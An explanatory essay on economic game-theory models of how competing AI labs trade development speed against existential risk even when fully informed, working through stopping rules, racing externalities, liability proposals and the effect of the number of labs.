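# Competition between AI labs and existential risk when nothing is hidden

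## What does it mean for AI labs to compete with nothing hidden?

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field call these companies labs and call the capability level of the most advanced lab the capability frontier. The labs compete for customers and investment, and a lab generally earns more as its own systems improve and less as its rivals' systems do. Some researchers and some lab leaders also warn that sufficiently capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, which would destroy the labs too. The worry about an AI race is that commercial rivalry might lead labs to push the frontier further into danger than a lab without rivals would.

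At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard when each side says it wants the same thing.

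Many explanations of why AI labs race rely on secrecy and mistrust. A lab cannot see how far its rival has got or check whether the rival has slowed down, and it suspects the rival's leaders of recklessness, so it assumes the worst and presses on. If secrecy and mistrust were the only causes, openness would end the race. One way to test this is to model labs with no secrecy or mistrust between them and work out whether they still race.

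Economists have long studied races between firms that hide nothing from each other. In the patent-race models of Loury (1979, *Market Structure and Innovation*), Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), and Harris and Vickers (1985, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*), firms that understand the whole contest still compete to innovate, although Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. These models include no shared disaster, as *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out, so they don't show how far rivals would develop a technology that could ruin all of them.

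### Four things called transparency

People use the word "transparency" for several kinds of knowledge, and labs can have some of them while lacking others.

- Labs can know the danger and the payoffs. For example, every lab has the same correct estimate of how likely the next generation of models is to cause a disaster, and knows what each rival would earn by being ahead.
- Labs can know each other's capabilities. For example, a lab knows how good its rival's best unreleased model is.
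- Labs can see each other's actions at once. For example, when a lab halts a training run, its rivals learn of it the same minute.
- Labs can have common knowledge of rationality. For example, each lab expects its rivals to stop when stopping pays, knows that they expect the same of it, and so on without end.

When all four conditions hold, nothing is hidden. Game theorists have their own names for some of them. Complete information means that all players know the rules of the game, everyone's payoffs and, here, the size of the danger. Perfect monitoring means that each lab sees its rivals' actions immediately and without error. *Racing to Ruin* uses "transparency" narrowly, to mean the speed at which one lab learns that another has stopped, and uses "trust" to mean the belief that a rival is rational.

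These distinctions matter because labs can be open about one thing and secretive about another. They could publish everything they know about the dangers of AI and still keep their strongest models to themselves for months. Fudenberg and Koh study a similar case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a lab cannot see its rival's internal capabilities until the rival deploys them. But knowing more can also make the race more dangerous, as learning a rival's capability can in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016).

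The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes common knowledge from mutual knowledge, a weaker condition which only requires that everybody knows the fact. Suppose two labs have each privately concluded that the next generation of models is too dangerous to build. This is mutual knowledge, but each lab may still believe that its rival has noticed nothing and will go ahead. If both announce the conclusion in the same room, neither learns anything new about the danger. But each now knows that the other knows, and knows that the other knows this too, which can change what both of them do.

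None of the four conditions binds the labs to an agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes cooperative games, in which players can make binding agreements before they play, from non-cooperative games, in which nobody can enforce a player's choice. Labs with nothing hidden are still in a non-cooperative game. Each lab can see everything and predict a great deal, but it decides alone and will slow down only if that is in its own interest.

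### A game with two labs

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for what the player will do at every point where it might have to choose, including points the game may never reach.

In this example, two labs, A and B, each already earn money from a working system. Each can stop development or continue. Lab A chooses first, and lab B sees A's choice before making its own. Each pair of invented numbers below gives A's expected profit and then B's, with the chance of disaster already counted in.

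| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The standard way to solve such a game is to start at the last move and work towards the first, a method called backward induction. If A has stopped, B gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so B stops. If A has continued, B gets 1 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so B continues. A can work this out in advance, so it knows it will get 4 by stopping and 2 by continuing. A therefore stops, and so does B.

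A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The pair of strategies just found is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not the only one. Suppose B plans to continue whatever A does. Then A gets 2 if it continues and 1 if it doesn't, so it continues, and B has no reason to change its plan. This is also an equilibrium, in which both labs race and each gets 2.

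This second equilibrium rests on a threat that B would not carry out. If A stopped, B would rather stop and get 4 than continue and get 3. Game theorists call such a threat empty. They exclude it by using a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from its strategy after any history of play, including histories that never occur. Only the equilibrium in which both labs stop passes this test. The result also depends on B seeing A's move. If the labs had to choose at the same time, both continuing would be a valid equilibrium alongside both stopping, because neither lab could move first and lead the other to stop.

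Now suppose the reward for being ahead is larger, so that a lab that continues alone expects 5 instead of 3. If A stops, B will continue, because it expects 5 from continuing and 4 from stopping. If A continues, B will continue too, as before. A therefore expects 1 if it stops and 2 if it continues, so it continues. Both labs end up with 2 when they could each have had 4 by stopping, although neither was ignorant of anything or mistaken about the other. David Hume described the same problem in 1740 with two farmers who each need the other's help at harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later foresees that her neighbour would have no reason to return the favour, so she does not help him, and both lose part of their crop.

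The two versions of the game match two situations that Fudenberg and Koh distinguish in *Racing to Ruin*. While the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a lab wants to continue whatever its rival does, so the labs race even when nothing is hidden. Once the risk is high enough, a lab wants to stop if and only if its rival stops as well. Openness can help considerably in this second situation, because the labs' difficulty is coordination.

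Backward induction also shows why the models need assumptions about what labs know of each other's reasoning. In the two-move game, A had to know B's payoffs and know that B is rational. In a four-move game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first player must also know that the second knows he is rational, and that she knows he thinks she is rational. Each extra move adds another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows. Labs that can stop at any moment have no fixed number of moves between them, so theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality.

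### How danger adds up, and when a single lab stops

In the table the danger disappeared into the payoffs. To work out how far labs go, one has to describe how the danger changes as the frontier advances, and economists do this with a hazard rate: the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Summing the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, and the probability of a disaster during the period is

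P = 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard).

With a hazard rate of 0.05 a year for five years, the cumulative hazard is 0.25 and P is about 22%. P is a little below 25% because each year's hazard matters only if the earlier years passed without disaster. If labs never stopped and the hazard rate stayed above some fixed positive level, the cumulative hazard would grow without limit and disaster would eventually be certain.

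*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, as if disaster would strike when the leading lab crossed some unknown level of capability. A lab that stops while nobody else is advancing the frontier therefore faces no further risk and keeps earning from what it has already built. The assumption is substantial, and it simplifies the decision to stop.

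Consider a lab with no active rival. Write π for its current profit per unit of time, r for the rate at which it discounts future money, g for the proportional growth rate of its profit while it develops, and λ for the hazard rate. If the lab stops now, it earns π forever, which is worth π/r today. Suppose instead that it continues for a short time dt and then stops. It collects π·dt in the meantime, but it has to wait for the permanent income that follows, and the cost of waiting is r·dt times π/r, which is also π·dt. These two amounts cancel. Two effects remain. The permanent income is larger by the fraction g·dt, and with probability λ·dt the lab loses it entirely. The net gain from continuing is

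(g − λ) · (π/r) · dt,

leaving out terms too small to matter when dt is short.

The lab continues while the proportional growth rate of its profit exceeds the hazard rate, and it stops when the two are equal. The discount rate affects the size of the gain or loss from continuing but not its sign, so patient and impatient labs stop at the same point.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations uses profit growth of 0.3 and a hazard rate of 0.2·exp(0.4t). The lab advances one unit of capability per unit of time, so t measures both, and the unit need not be a year. With these values, the lab stops when 0.2·exp(0.4t) = 0.3. That gives exp(0.4t) = 1.5, so t = 2.5·ln 1.5, or about 1.01. By then the cumulative hazard has reached 0.25, the same as in the five-year example, so the probability of disaster before the lab stops is again about 22%.

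This lab knows exactly how dangerous its work is and has no competitors. It still accepts a more than one-in-five chance of disaster, because it would lose only its own future profit, and the chance to raise that profit outweighs the risk of losing it. A good part of the danger in these models therefore exists even without competition.

### Three benchmarks

Saying that competition takes labs too far requires a stopping point to compare them with. There are three in the models, and they can be far apart.

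The monopolist benchmark is the point at which a lab would stop if its rival stayed at zero capability. The rule above still applies, with profit growth measured against that idle rival. Fudenberg and Koh call this lab a monopolist, though in some of their examples the rival keeps a share of the market.

The joint-profit benchmark is the point at which the labs would stop if they chose one common rule to maximise their combined profit. It differs from the monopolist's stopping point because each lab's progress reduces the other's earnings. A lab deciding alone ignores this loss, but labs deciding together subtract it from the growth rate before comparing the result with the hazard.

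The social optimum is what a planner would choose after counting the gains and losses of everyone, including people outside the labs. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the labs only their future profits, and they note that labs would find restraint easier to sustain if they took any of the wider losses into account. People outside the labs also gain from better AI, through cheaper services or new medicines, so a planner would weigh those gains against the losses from a disaster.

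The numbers from the single-lab case show how much the choice matters. Assume the hazard is the same, a lab's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.3, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 0.05. The monopolist still stops at 1.01, with a 22% chance of disaster. Two labs under a common rule stop when the hazard reaches 0.25 (0.3 minus 0.05), which happens at 2.5·ln 1.25, or about 0.56, with about a 12% chance of disaster. If the labs' profits make up 1% of everything a disaster would destroy, and the rest does not grow with AI, development raises the total at a rate of only 0.0025. The hazard begins at 0.2, so the planner would never let development start. Benefits to outsiders would have to be enormous to change this, because the total would have to grow at a rate above 0.2.

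Suppose two competing labs both stopped at 1.01. Compared with the monopolist, competition would have added no danger. Compared with the joint-profit rule, it would have pushed the frontier almost twice as far and nearly doubled the chance of disaster. Compared with the planner's choice, the entire 22% risk would be excess. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh use the monopolist as the lower bound on how far competing labs go. In this example, the monopolist is the most permissive of the three standards, so labs could match it and still go much further than they would jointly choose, or than people outside the labs would want.

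## Which costs does a fully informed lab still leave out of its decision?

A lab can know a cost exactly and still leave it out of its decision because the cost falls on others. Economists call such a cost an externality. A factory may know exactly how much its waste harms the fishermen downstream, but knowing this doesn't reduce its profit. Better information corrects mistakes about the size of a cost without changing who bears it. The racing externality is the harm a lab's speed does to others, which the lab leaves out of its decision.

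Take an invented example in which two labs are worth $100 billion each and one of them can speed up its research. Speeding up would raise that lab's value by $5 billion and add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that destroys both labs. The lab expects to gain $5 billion and lose $1 billion, so it speeds up. It leaves out three costs:

- Profit taken from the rival. If $2 billion of the gain comes from the rival's customers, the rival loses that $2 billion.
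- The rival's share of the disaster. The extra risk costs the rival $1 billion too.
- The losses of everyone else. If people outside the labs stand to lose $10 trillion, the extra risk costs them $100 billion.

Two labs deciding together would count the rival's losses and still find a gain of $1 billion from speeding up. A planner who also counted outsiders would find a loss of $99 billion, or $89 billion if better AI brought outsiders $10 billion in benefits. The lab would still speed up even if all these figures were common knowledge between the labs.

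### Two equal labs that stop together

Fudenberg and Koh isolate the profit that labs take from each other by asking what two equal labs would gain if they could commit to stopping at the same moment. The calculation is the same as for a single lab, with profit growth g, hazard rate λ and value π/r, except that it also subtracts b, the rate at which a rival's progress lowers a lab's profit. If both labs continue for a short time dt and then stop together, the value of each changes by

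(g − b − λ) · (π/r) · dt.

A lab that took its rival's capability as fixed would ignore b and stop once λ reached g. The frozen-rival threshold is the first point at which a lab that reasons this way, and is as capable as its rival, would stop. At that point g and λ cancel, and the formula reduces to −b · (π/r) · dt. The gap between the private and the joint calculation is therefore exactly the profit that each lab takes from the other. In the earlier example, with g = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the frozen-rival threshold is 1.01. Each lab on its own is indifferent there between stopping and going a little further, but if both go further, each loses 5% of its value per unit of time.

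The rival's losses in a disaster do not affect this result. In the model, only the leading capability level creates danger, so two labs advancing side by side create no more danger than one. Together they have twice as much to lose, but they also gain twice as much growth, so the balance for each lab stays the same. A lab that continued after its rival had stopped would still endanger the rival's profit, but this result compares only cases where both labs stop together. The rival's losses matter much more when every lab's research adds danger.

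### Three labs in a takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models that case. Its labs are in a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, the lab chooses a constant share for capability research, and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab chooses. At a given level of capability, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, but research also speeds up as the AI improves.

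The hazard in this model has two sources. Using an AI system of a given capability creates danger every month, and training a stronger one creates danger with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the standard rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

Delay therefore lets labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to danger for more months. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. When labs race in his main scenario, this value is 8.3%, so a month's delay by all of them would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083 and reduce the chance of disaster from 75% to about 73%.

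A disaster at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. If there is no disaster, every lab keeps a basic value and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive at the same time.

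Gan then works out each decision-maker's hurdle, the value a month of delay must have before they accept it. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The only downside is that the payoff comes a month later. The labs discount it at 0.25% a month, so the hurdle is 0.25%.

A racing lab considers slowing down alone. It loses the same 0.25% from waiting and another 2.5% from its reduced chance of winning, which makes 2.75%. With three labs, its own research creates only a third of the hazard, so its delay reduces the total by only a third as much as a common delay would. The month must be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the lab accepts it. In general, the racing hurdle is

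N·r + κ·(N − 1)·p,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the link between early arrival and the prize, and p the prize's share of the industry's final value. Of the 8.3%, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the uncounted share of the hazard for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

The labs in Gan's model know all of this about themselves and each other, but each sets its research share once and cannot change it in response to a rival. The model can therefore show whether labs race under complete information, but not whether seeing a rival slow down would help them.

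### How large is the gap?

In the main scenario, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of disaster. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 5.8%. The model produces the second pair of figures, but the first pair are inputs, taken from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress. The group offered them "for the sake of example", along with three companies and a risk of around 40% under stricter regulation. Gan added his own assumptions, including that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race at this speed, and how differently they would behave under a common rule, but it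 does not predict that they will race this fast.

The common rule cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 0.06%, and the takeoff still ends within six years only because compute grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best share for capability research would be 7.7%, with a 47% chance of disaster. Most of the benefit in the main scenario therefore depends on the labs being able to wait for years.

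The common rule also leaves out everyone outside the labs. Counting them would lower the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.0025% if the labs' stakes were again 1% of what a disaster would destroy and the other 99% did not depend on when the AI arrived. The hurdle would be higher if outsiders were also impatient for the benefits of AI.

To find out how much each force contributes, Gan removes them one at a time.

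| | Compute for capability research | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 75% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs first count all the hazard they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

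The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest adds 2.5% to a lab's private cost of waiting a month. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will wait only if the month is worth three times that cost, so the 2.5% becomes 7.5%. Research would be far slower under either force alone than under both, and the contest's contribution can't be given as a single percentage.

How much of the gap each cause explains also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second. The average is 44%, so the uncounted hazard explains more of the gap.

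### Published findings and lone restraint

If every lab published all its capability findings at once, all the labs would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. One lab's research would bring everyone's arrival forward and increase everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the whole hazard against its own impatience. Gan shows that the labs would slow down to the same pace as under the common rule, without any agreement.

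A lab that publishes its research gives up its lead, because rivals can use the findings. If they could only see how good its model was, they still couldn't build it, and the lab would keep its lead. The result is also fragile, because a delay before publication would give the publishing lab a head start, and keeping some research private would give a lab a reason to speed up again. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too.

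One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved when all three labs follow the rule. With a milder limit of 10%, the lone lab lowers the chance to 68%, compared with 52% if all three adopt the limit. Whether rivals slow down at all in response to a small cut depends on the prize. They slow down if it is large enough relative to the labs' basic value and speed up if it is smaller, and Gan's main scenario lies exactly on the boundary.

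A voluntary promise by all three labs to follow the common rule would also fail. At that pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% a racing lab requires, so each lab would want to speed up again.

Safety requirements help, but labs offset part of the benefit. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, using compute that would otherwise serve customers. The chance of disaster falls to 53.6%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%. Gan therefore argues that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

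More labs make the race faster in his model, because each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. Two labs would spend 11% of compute on capability research, with a 53% probability of disaster. Four would spend the maximum of 95%, with an 81% probability of disaster. These figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself add hazard.

### Where the calibration breaks down

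Gan could not fit his model to every scenario. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on spending half their compute on capability research. The shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous and delay is worth less. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better by slowing almost to zero or racing at the maximum. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest from his main scenario, labs still race at the 95% maximum.

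The calibration also fails if the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%. Delay then reduces the hazard so little that impatience and the uncounted hazard alone push labs past the 50% share, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate at 5 to 10%, below this limit, though he expects the risk of a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates. His finding that labs race much faster than they would jointly choose holds in most of his checks, but the large role of the contest depends on the danger being high.

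### Deploying at an expected loss

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down removes at least its own third of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, 2026; first released in December 2025) considers players who remove none of it by holding back. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the equations apply equally to two labs.

Either player can be the first to deploy a very capable AI system. Write A for the value of the system, q for the probability that it is safe, I for the cost of deploying it, D for each player's loss in a disaster, and S for the follower's share of the value. The expected payoffs are

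leader: (1 − S)·q·A − (1 − q)·D − I

follower: S·q·A − (1 − q)·D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − q)·D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect which one the player prefers.

For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the system has a 0.8 probability of being safe, a disaster costs each player 200, and the follower gets nothing. A player prefers leading to following once the system is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if it is worth more than 62.5. At a value of 30, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 40, so each player would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 62.5 the suicide region. Doubling the cost of a disaster leaves the lower limit at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 112.5. Tan concludes that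 a serious but survivable accident would not stop the race merely by convincing the players that a disaster would be worse than they had thought.

Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. If neither deploys at a value of 30, both avoid the disaster and do better than −26. Tan contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff, where a larger potential disaster does deter a first strike, but the contrast depends on his assumptions about waiting. He sets the payoff from waiting to zero in the nuclear case, but in the AI case he sets it to what a player gets when the rival goes ahead. He defends the difference by saying that the AI race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is the default. Backward induction might support him, because if somebody is sure to deploy once the value is high enough, each player has a reason to move slightly earlier, and then earlier still. But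 Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves optimal timing to later research. He shows that fully informed players in this region would deploy if they expected each other to, but not that they must expect it.

Tan's discussion of monitoring fits this reading. If a player can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can ignore the race and wait until deployment is worthwhile. Once the rival gets close, the same openness could set off a sprint, because a player that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first.

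Beliefs about who is safer can shift the thresholds considerably. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.7. In the example, deploying first would then spare it an expected loss of 20, twice the cost of deployment, so it would want to lead whatever the system was worth. Tan calls this additional incentive the saviour premium. Openness would help here, because labs that share the same correct estimates cannot both believe they are the safer one, as two secretive labs can. The less safe lab would prefer to lead only if the system was worth more than about 43, up from 14 if it thought both systems equally likely to fail.

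### Does the region need a winner who takes everything?

Tan often attributes the race to a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. His equations do not require this. Setting the two limits of the region equal shows that it exists whenever the follower's share S is below

S* = (1 − q)·D / (I + 2·(1 − q)·D).

In the example, S* is 44%. If the follower got 30% of the value, the region would run from about 31 to 89. The argument holds only if the leader gets sufficiently more than the follower. As the disaster grows relative to the cost of deployment, S* approaches one half, so with a large enough disaster, deployment at an expected loss is still possible even when the value is divided fairly equally.

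Tan also works out when a planner would deploy. The planner adds up both players' payoffs and so counts the disaster twice. In the example, it would deploy only if the system were worth at least 112.5. A single player that waited until it could break even would deploy at 62.5, and the difference is the rival's share of the disaster. Tan calls this planner social, but when the players are two labs, it corresponds to the joint-profit benchmark.

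### Can liability make the leader pay?

Tan proposes a financial liability that falls on the leader alone. It therefore doesn't cancel out when a player compares leading with following, and it raises the value at which the player wants to deploy first. If the follower gets nothing, a liability of 2D raises that value to the planner's threshold.

The obvious weakness is that an existential disaster leaves nobody to pay or to collect. Tan would therefore make the lab deposit the money before deployment, with a bond or in escrow, and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whatever happens afterwards. But in his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the disaster occurs, when the loss no longer matters to a lab that the disaster has destroyed. The rule he describes in words would be more credible and require a smaller deposit. In the example, it would need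 a deposit of only 80 to have the same effect as the 400 required by the formula.

Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He expects liability to work best for severe but survivable accidents, and argues that it would also make extinction less likely, because a lab can't tell in advance which kind of accident its system might cause. That is plausible if the same safety work prevents both survivable accidents and extinction. But he concedes that a lab might still forfeit its deposit for the chance to dominate, so he combines liability with a treaty under which the labs share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to get at least 44%. Both remedies need an authority that can hold the deposits or divide the prize, and the labs could be fully informed and still lack one.

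## Does the number of labs matter when each must choose between speed and safety?

A government that cannot make labs sign a treaty or post a bond may still be able to influence how many labs there are, for example by allowing or blocking mergers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how the number of competitors affects the danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each lab in their model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. The first lab to reach AGI gets a very large reward, but a disaster hits every lab, whichever of them caused it.

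The paper's main result is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more labs raises both total speed and the conditional risk, which is the chance that AGI causes a disaster once it arrives. The argument does not assume that any lab misjudges the danger or its rivals.

### Dividing a fixed pool

The example below uses invented rules and numbers, but its results follow the same pattern as those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Each lab divides its resources between speed and safety. If the labs spent all their combined resources on speed, they would reach AGI in two years on average. If they spent a quarter on speed, it would take eight. The chance that the first lab to arrive causes a disaster equals the share of its own resources it spent on speed. The winner gains $100 billion if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs each lab $100 billion. The labs know all these figures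 and discount the future at 5% a year. Each sets its share once and cannot change it in response to its rivals.

Write a for the share a lab spends on speed, and U for what the lab expects to get, in billions of dollars, from a race that is still under way. If the lab reaches AGI first, it gains 100 with probability 1 − a and loses 100 with probability a, which comes to 100 − 200a. It also gives up U, because the race is over. The lab's chance of arriving in any given month is proportional to a, so it chooses a to maximise

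a · (100 − 200a − U),

which gives a = (100 − U)/400. The more a lab expects from the race as it stands, the less it hurries to end it.

A single lab with the whole pool expects $42 billion and spends 14.5% on speed. If the pool is split between two labs and both keep spending 14.5%, each is half as fast, so total speed and conditional risk don't change. But each lab now has only half the chance of winning and still faces the whole disaster, so the race is worth only $16.7 billion to it. With less to lose by ending the race, each lab would do better to raise its own share to 20.5%. When both do this, the race becomes worse for both, and they settle at 22.1%, so the same pool produces more speed and less safety than it did with one lab.

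| Labs sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and conditional risk | Average time to AGI | What each lab expects from the race | Share under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 13.8 years | $42.0 billion | 14.5% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 9.0 years | $11.6 billion | 10.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 8.0 years | $0 | 8.7% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 7.3 years | −$9.4 billion | 6.3% |

Part of the rise in speed spending from one lab to two occurs because each lab is smaller. A lab with half the pool and an idle rival would spend 17.4% on speed, because it would face a longer wait and be more impatient. An active rival raises this to 22.1%, so competition leads these fully informed labs to take more risk than a monopolist of the same size would.

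The joint-profit benchmark, in the last column of the table, falls as the number of labs grows, because each additional lab would lose another $100 billion in a disaster. The gap between what labs do and what they would jointly choose therefore widens, since the first rises while the second falls.

### When labs race at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of labs above which labs race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that number, labs expect to gain from AGI.

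In the example, the critical size is three. With five labs, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and AGI arrives safely 72.7% of the time, so each lab's expected winnings are $14.5 billion. The 27.3% chance of disaster costs each lab an expected $27.3 billion. Each lab therefore expects to lose $12.8 billion when AGI arrives, or $9.4 billion after discounting for the wait.

A lab that gave up would see its expected loss double to $18.8 billion, because it would lose its chance at the prize and would still suffer if one of the other four caused a disaster. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She says a disaster affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

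All five labs would be better off if none of them built AGI, because they would then lose nothing. But if four stopped for good, the fifth would expect to gain $17.2 billion by carrying on alone, so stopping together is not an equilibrium when labs choose once. In *The Suicide Region* (2025), the first version of Tan's paper, players deploy at an expected loss because they assume that their rival will deploy if they wait. The example does not need this assumption, because a lab would want to continue even if it knew that all the others had stopped.

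If V is the prize and D is each lab's loss in a disaster, the critical size in the example is 2 + V/D. More labs can race before their expected gain disappears if the prize is larger or the disaster less severe. Two labs expect to gain however bad the disaster, because they spend more on safety when the potential loss is larger. This result depends on the example's assumption that enough safety spending could remove the danger entirely.

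The result also depends on how much each lab loses in a disaster. Adding a lab reduces what each lab can expect to win but not what it would lose, which makes sense if the people running the lab fear for their lives. If they only fear losing the business, the loss should shrink with the lab's market share. Suppose five labs divide a total loss of $100 billion between them. Each then spends 40% on speed, up from 27% in the table, and still expects to gain $3.8 billion when AGI arrives. In this version, labs no longer race at an expected loss, but the race is more dangerous.

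### More resources for each lab

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every lab more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It lowers the conditional risk if the number of labs is below the critical size and raises it if the number is above.

In the example, the direction changes because of U. More resources bring the end of the race closer, so the labs discount its outcome less. If they expect to gain, the race becomes worth more to them and they take more care not to ruin it. When a single lab's resources double, its expected gain rises from $42 billion to $53.7 billion and it cuts its speed share from 14.5% to 11.6%, which is still enough to bring AGI forward by about five years. If the labs expect to lose, the loss also comes sooner and so counts for more. With five labs, the expected loss grows from $9.4 billion to $11.4 billion. Holding back would now postpone that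 loss by less, so each lab puts slightly more into speed.

Conditional risk can fall while the risk over the next few years rises. The chance of a disaster by a given date is

P(disaster by the date) = P(AGI by the date) × P(disaster, given AGI).

Extra resources raise the first factor and may lower the second. The next table shows what happens when every lab's resources double.

| Labs | Conditional risk | Average time to AGI | Risk of disaster within ten years |
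|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% → 11.6% | 13.8 → 8.6 years | 7.5% → 7.9% |
| 2 | 22.1% → 21.4% | 9.0 → 4.7 years | 14.8% → 18.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% → 25.0% | 8.0 → 4.0 years | 17.8% → 22.9% |
| 5 | 27.3% → 27.8% | 7.3 → 3.6 years | 20.4% → 26.1% |

With two labs, doubling resources makes AGI slightly safer when it comes, but the risk within ten years rises by four percentage points because AGI is much more likely to have arrived by then. Over a long enough period, the two measures agree, since AGI eventually arrives in every row. The conditional risk is the better guide for someone who thinks AGI is inevitable and that delay alone won't make it safer. The ten-year figure matters more if delay does help, for instance because researchers outside the labs make progress on safety or governments write better rules. The example leaves out both possibilities, so it understates the benefit of delay.

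### Can a third competitor make the race safer?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that competitors are less reckless when there are more than two of them. In his model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a technology, rather than drawing on a shared pool of resources. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past some unknown level causes a catastrophe for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and the player with the strongest technology is most likely to win.

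The least restricted AI determines the risk for everyone. A player that is more careful than its rivals makes nobody safer and only reduces its own chance of winning, so all players end up with the same restrictions. The player that values winning most determines how loose these restrictions can be. If no other player has any restrictions, a player gains nothing by keeping its own, so an equilibrium with no restrictions is always possible. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium.

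A single lab would be safer than two, since it has nobody to beat. But as the number of labs grows beyond two, slightly loosening safety is less likely to win a lab the prize. The lab's loss in a catastrophe shrinks much less, because its own survival is at stake however many rivals it has. Each lab therefore has less reason to loosen safety. Polborn proves this for prizes that the labs value no more than survival.

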